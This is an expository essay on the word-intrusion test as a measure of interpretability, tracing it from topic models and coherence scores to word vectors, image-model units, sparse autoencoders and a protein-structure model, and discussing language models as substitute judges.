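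The newest comparison, *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (March 2026), used much longer documents, 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals. It compared six kinds of topic model and had philosophy students answer word intrusion puzzles. Two of the models, Top2Vec and BERTopic, group documents by vectors that represent their content. Top2Vec then describes each group by the words whose vectors lie closest to its centre, while BERTopic chooses words that are more typical of the group than of the other documents.

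Top2Vec had the highest coherence of the six, between .72 and .80 depending on the number of topics, but the students found only 69.3% of its intruders, the lowest rate. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, .52 to .62, but the highest rate, 90.0%. The coherence score was C_V, so the result isn't direct evidence about NPMI.

Confidence intervals for the individual models are wide, so most of the ranking is uncertain. Some intruders were also harder to spot because they happened to be close in meaning to the topic's own words. Correcting for this left BERTopic first and Top2Vec last. Top2Vec did best on a second test, in which students saw eight words and said whether they came from one topic or two. Its topics are distinct from each other even if the words within each topic don't fit together well.

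### Why researchers still use the scores

Human judgments are slow and expensive. If Hoyle and colleagues had asked 15 people to judge 50 topics for each of the 164 settings they tried, they would have needed 123,000 answers for each model on each task. They used NPMI to narrow down the settings instead, which seems to have been their only practical option.

A computed score is also reproducible if researchers report the reference text, the window and the number of words. The good agreement that Lau and colleagues found for averages of older models still stands, though it comes from nine models and eight judges. Doogan and Buntine themselves expect coherence scores to remain important in applied work, especially with reference text suited to the collection. The scores are reasonable for discarding clearly bad settings of a familiar model, but they are poor evidence that a new kind of model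 has more understandable topics than an old one, which is what the 40 papers used them for.

### Language models as judges

Large language models are another possible substitute for human judges. The obvious approach is to give them the same word intrusion and rating tasks that people were given. *PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to do this had mixed results, and that ordinary coherence scores sometimes matched human judgments better than the language models did.

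In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the language model reads documents instead of topics and produces five keywords for each. These are compared with the ten words to which the topic model gives the highest probability in the same document. The score measures how well the two lists agree, either by counting shared words or by comparing word vectors. On a collection for which people had already chosen keywords, scores based on the language model's keywords correlated with scores based on the human ones at .50 to .68. Neural topic models scored little better than LDA on this measure.

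This score couldn't distinguish the clean topics from the stirred ones in the earlier example of animals and food, a weakness that Yang and colleagues don't discuss. A topic model's most probable words for a document come from blending its topics according to the document's proportions, the same sum used to calculate likelihood. The clean and stirred topics give identical blends for any document that both can fit, so likelihood can't distinguish them either. Yang and colleagues do warn that models built to maximise the score could pick up the language model's biases, and they recommend using the score alongside other measures.

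PROXANN evaluates each topic separately. A judge reads 15 top words and seven documents from one topic, writes a label for their common theme, then rates how well seven more documents fit the label and ranks them. A topic does well if the documents that people consider a good fit are also the ones where the model gives that topic a large share. Hoyle and colleagues collected human answers for 48 topics from three topic models, on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills, and gave the same tasks to several language models. LDA did at least as well with the human judges as the two newer topic models.

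When rating single documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was at least as close to the other judges as a randomly chosen person was 56% of the time on Wikipedia and 65% on the bills. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were only 22% and 30%. The paper claims that the best models can stand in for a person, but the statistical test behind that claim is slightly lenient toward the language model because it is cheaper.

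Ranking whole topics from good to bad proved harder. The best language model's ranking had a correlation of .48 with the human ranking on Wikipedia and .34 on the bills. One person's ranking had correlations of .41 and .09 with everyone else's, so people hardly agreed about the bills. NPMI's correlations were −.15 and .01, so it did not predict these judgments, but it uses only the top words and this test is mainly about documents.

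Matching one human judge is also a lower standard than replacing a group of them. When several people disagree about what a topic means, their disagreement suggests that the topic is poor, and a single simulated judge doesn't provide that evidence. The human judges were crowdworkers rather than researchers with a question of their own, and all the text was in English.

Both studies used language models from 2024 and 2025. Those of late 2026 are far more capable, but they won't necessarily agree better with people. Hoyle and colleagues suspect that language models sometimes interpreted Wikipedia topics too narrowly because they drew on more knowledge of the subjects than the human judges had. A model that recognises "basidia" may overrate the same obscure topics that NPMI does.

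## Can the same test show whether parts of other models are interpretable?

The intruder test works for any part of a model that responds strongly to some items and weakly to others, even if the items aren't words. Researchers take the items with the strongest response, add one with a weak response, and see whether people can spot it. They have used this test, or something close to it, on word vectors, image models and language models.

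### Word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them. Researchers call each position in the list a dimension, and a single dimension usually means nothing to a person. In GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, the words with the most extreme values on one dimension include "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational".

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used word intrusion on word vectors in 2012, and *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) followed their approach. Its puzzles were much like those from 2009, but used a dimension's four top words instead of a topic's five, so a random guess is right one time in five. Faruqui and colleagues converted four sets of word vectors into longer ones in which more than 90% of the numbers are zero, and people's accuracy at finding the intruder rose from 57% to 71%. The sparse vectors also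 did better on standard language tasks, with an average score of 75.2, against 71.0 for the originals.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, made a similar conversion with a small neural network. They tested 300 dimensions of each set of vectors, with three crowdworkers per puzzle and a majority vote:

| Starting vectors | Unconverted | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
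|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

People did little better than guessing on the unconverted vectors. The earlier method also did much worse than it had in Faruqui and colleagues' test, perhaps partly because they had tested only the 25 dimensions that varied most in each set, while Subramanian and colleagues chose dimensions at random.

SPINE's settings were chosen to maximise Lau and colleagues' coherence score while limiting how much information the vectors lost. Without that limit, the most coherent dimensions came from vectors that had lost much of the original information and did poorly on other tasks. Using 2,000 or more dimensions instead of 1,000 also made the vectors easier to interpret, but performance again fell severely.

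Word intrusion has since become the "de facto" test of interpretability for word vectors, according to *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024).

### A place in a wider scheme

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of interpretability into three kinds: experts doing a real task, ordinary people doing a simplified one, and computed scores that involve no people. They put the intruder test of Chang and colleagues in the second group, as a form of forward simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input, then predicts the model's output. In an intruder test, the person tries to distinguish the model's true output from a corrupted version. The intruder test matches the definition only loosely, because the person gets no explanation apart from the items themselves.

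Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success on the real task as strong evidence, and they think computed scores are most appropriate once human experiments have validated them. Human experiments had not validated NPMI for the neural topic models that relied on it.

### Image models

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied forward simulation to GoogLeNet, a network that classifies images. Each unit in the network responds to some pattern, such as stripes or part of an object. A judge sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new photographs activates it strongly, so a judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time.

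Judges were right 92% of the time when the example images were photographs, but only 82% of the time when they were synthetic. Researchers often show what a unit responds to with synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate the unit as much as possible. Experts did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image", so a unit can pass this test even when the researchers can't say what it responds to.

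Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test ranged from about 60% to 85%. Some had trained on a million images and others on 400 million. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every model, and units were no easier to interpret in models that were larger, more accurate or trained on more data. People did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. With synthetic examples, people's scores may even have fallen as the models' accuracy rose.

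This agrees with the weaker version of the 2009 finding, that a model can get better at its task without becoming easier to understand. The measurements are more reliable than in 2009, since 30 people judged every unit. But there are only nine models, and most of the differences between them are not statistically significant.

The 80% figure also depends on the choice being easy, because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's response. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs from around the 99th percentile instead, which made the choice slightly harder. Scores dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. The units that were clearest in the easy version weren't reliably the clearest in the harder one.

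Both word vector studies cite "Reading Tea Leaves" as the source of their test, but neither image study cites it. Borowski and colleagues credit forward simulation to Doshi-Velez and Kim, so the connection with topic models is indirect.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Many of its individual units are active in contexts that seem unrelated, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a few active features out of many, often thousands. SPINE was an early example, applied to word vectors. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard quantity that training minimises:

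$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Here x is the list of activations, h is the list of feature values, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x from h. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term is the sum of the feature values, which are never negative, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term measures whether a person can understand a feature.

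Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured interpretability with an intruder test, citing both Chang and colleagues and the image studies. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each puzzle tests one autoencoder feature. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and has to pick the intruder. The feature is active at a similar strength in four of the passages and inactive in the intruder, which activates other features. The tokens where the feature is active are highlighted, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. A judge who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

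Human accuracy averaged 65% across 56 features and 78% for passages with the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who knew how the puzzles worked, so other people might do worse. They answered only 10 to 20 puzzles for most features. With 15 puzzles, a feature's score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the share of features above 80% is a rough figure.

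The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of .85 with the human scores. It mostly scored lower than the humans did, which suggests that it wasn't passing features by finding patterns too obscure for people. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores correlated at .87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at .86 and .69 with theirs. The judge has to be capable enough, though, as Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders.

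Paulo and Belrose also tried puzzles in which the feature was active in all five passages, but at a different strength in one. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among the strongest ones 51% of the time, which would be impossible if the feature switched on for a single meaning. It did worse than chance, at about 13%, when the odd passage was a strong one among weak ones. What a feature responds to therefore often changes with its strength, and a test that uses only the strongest examples would miss this.

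### Why not score a written explanation?

Researchers usually evaluate a feature by having a language model read passages that activate it and write a short explanation, then having a language model use the explanation to predict which other passages activate it. Paulo and Belrose object that a low score could mean either that the feature is unclear or that the explanation is bad. The score also depends on the prompts and on the examples used to write the explanation. They also reject the assumption that an interpretable feature's meaning must fit into a few words. They think it's enough that a person can intuitively tell which passages activate the feature.

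The human intruder scores correlated at .84 with the language model's intruder scores, but at only .69 and .50 with two scores based on written explanations. Two versions of the same task should agree more closely than two different tasks, so the higher correlation doesn't prove that the intruder test is the better measure.

Explanations are also useful because people need a description in words to search for a feature or report what it does, and an intruder score doesn't provide one. I think it's best to run the intruder test first and then check an explanation separately, as a recent study of proteins did.

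### A protein model

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the test to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. The puzzles contained stretches of a protein's amino acid chain instead of passages of text. The only judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A feature passed if the judge found the intruder at least half the time, and 17 of 141 features (12%) passed.

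The 12% estimate applies only to features that are active fairly rarely, a group Jedryszek and Crook chose to sample after an earlier sample had given a null result. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. One feature scored .42 and failed, although it was active disproportionately often at known zinc-binding sites.

A more serious problem is that the language model judging the puzzles may have just noticed that the same amino acid kept being highlighted. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that picks the intruder using only which amino acids are highlighted. The rule was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the language model (34.3%), and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the language model also passed with the rule. A repeated amino acid is a real pattern, but a biologist would usually care more about what that part of the protein does. Jedryszek and Crook recommend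 using intruders with the same amino acid highlighted. The text puzzles may have a similar weakness, since a feature active only on one word would be easy to recognise from the highlighting.

The judge's settings also affect its accuracy. On 20 features known to track a single amino acid, the judge was 17% accurate when it could write at most 16 tokens and 97% accurate when it could write up to 512. A researcher who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the features were meaningless.

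In a separate step, a language model wrote a description of each of the 17 features, and Jedryszek and Crook checked the descriptions against protein databases. All 17 were right about the amino acid, and claims about its surroundings or function held up in 11 of the 16 testable cases.

Language models have also begun to replace people in the image task. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Terra to judge 5,000 pairs of images for each combination of dataset and image model. Paulo and Belrose consider such judges valid only insofar as they agree with people, and no one has yet compared their judgments with people's for the Boltz-1 features.

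### Are interpretable features more useful?

Amplifying a feature while a language model writes can steer the text towards a concept, such as cake. Wang and colleagues examined whether autoencoders with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently. They scored interpretability using written explanations rather than an intruder test, so the result applies only indirectly to intruder scores.

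The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of .298, with a 95% confidence interval of .16 to .42. If you picked two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest, at .54, for the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 features active at a time. For those with about 520 active, it was −.22, which could easily be due to chance.

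Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the language model's probabilities for the next token. Steering improved by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. These correlations compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether an interpretable feature steers better than a less interpretable one from the same autoencoder.

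*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested another use of sparse autoencoders, detecting properties of a text from a language model's activations. On 113 datasets, adding classifiers built on autoencoder features to a set of standard methods gave no consistent benefit, even when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The study didn't measure how interpretable the features were, but the result counts against assuming that a more readable description of the activations will also be more useful.

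### What a correct answer shows

When judges find the intruder, they have seen something that the other items share, but this doesn't show that the model uses the feature in that way, or at all. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, amplifying a feature often barely changed the next-token probabilities, and such a feature could still pass an intruder test easily. Jedryszek and Crook make the same point about their zinc features. To find out whether Boltz-1 uses them, someone would have to alter them and see how its predictions change.

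The score also depends on how hard the intruder is to spot, as it did for topics. If the intruder is very different from the other items, a judge can spot it with only a vague idea of what the others have in common.

Even so, the test measures interpretability more directly than reconstruction error or sparsity does. If a feature's examples have nothing visible in common, judges will do no better than chance, but the autoencoder could still score well on both of the other measures. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that reconstruction error is easy to optimise but may not match the goal of understanding a network.

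Training can even favour less intuitive features. Suppose a language model represents French text by one direction in its activations and legal text by another, at right angles to the first. An autoencoder with one feature for each can rebuild the activations for a French contract perfectly with both features at a value of 1, for a total of 2. A second autoencoder with an extra feature just for French legal text can rebuild the same activations equally well with that feature alone, at a value of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours the second autoencoder because its total is lower, even though its "French" feature is inactive on French contracts.

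An intruder test might not reveal that a feature is narrower than it looks. For example, a feature might seem to respond to French text in general but not respond to French contracts. If the intruder is in English, judges will find it easily and the "French" feature will look clear. They would have trouble only if the intruder were a French contract, which would rarely happen unless the researchers deliberately chose intruders close to the feature's apparent meaning.
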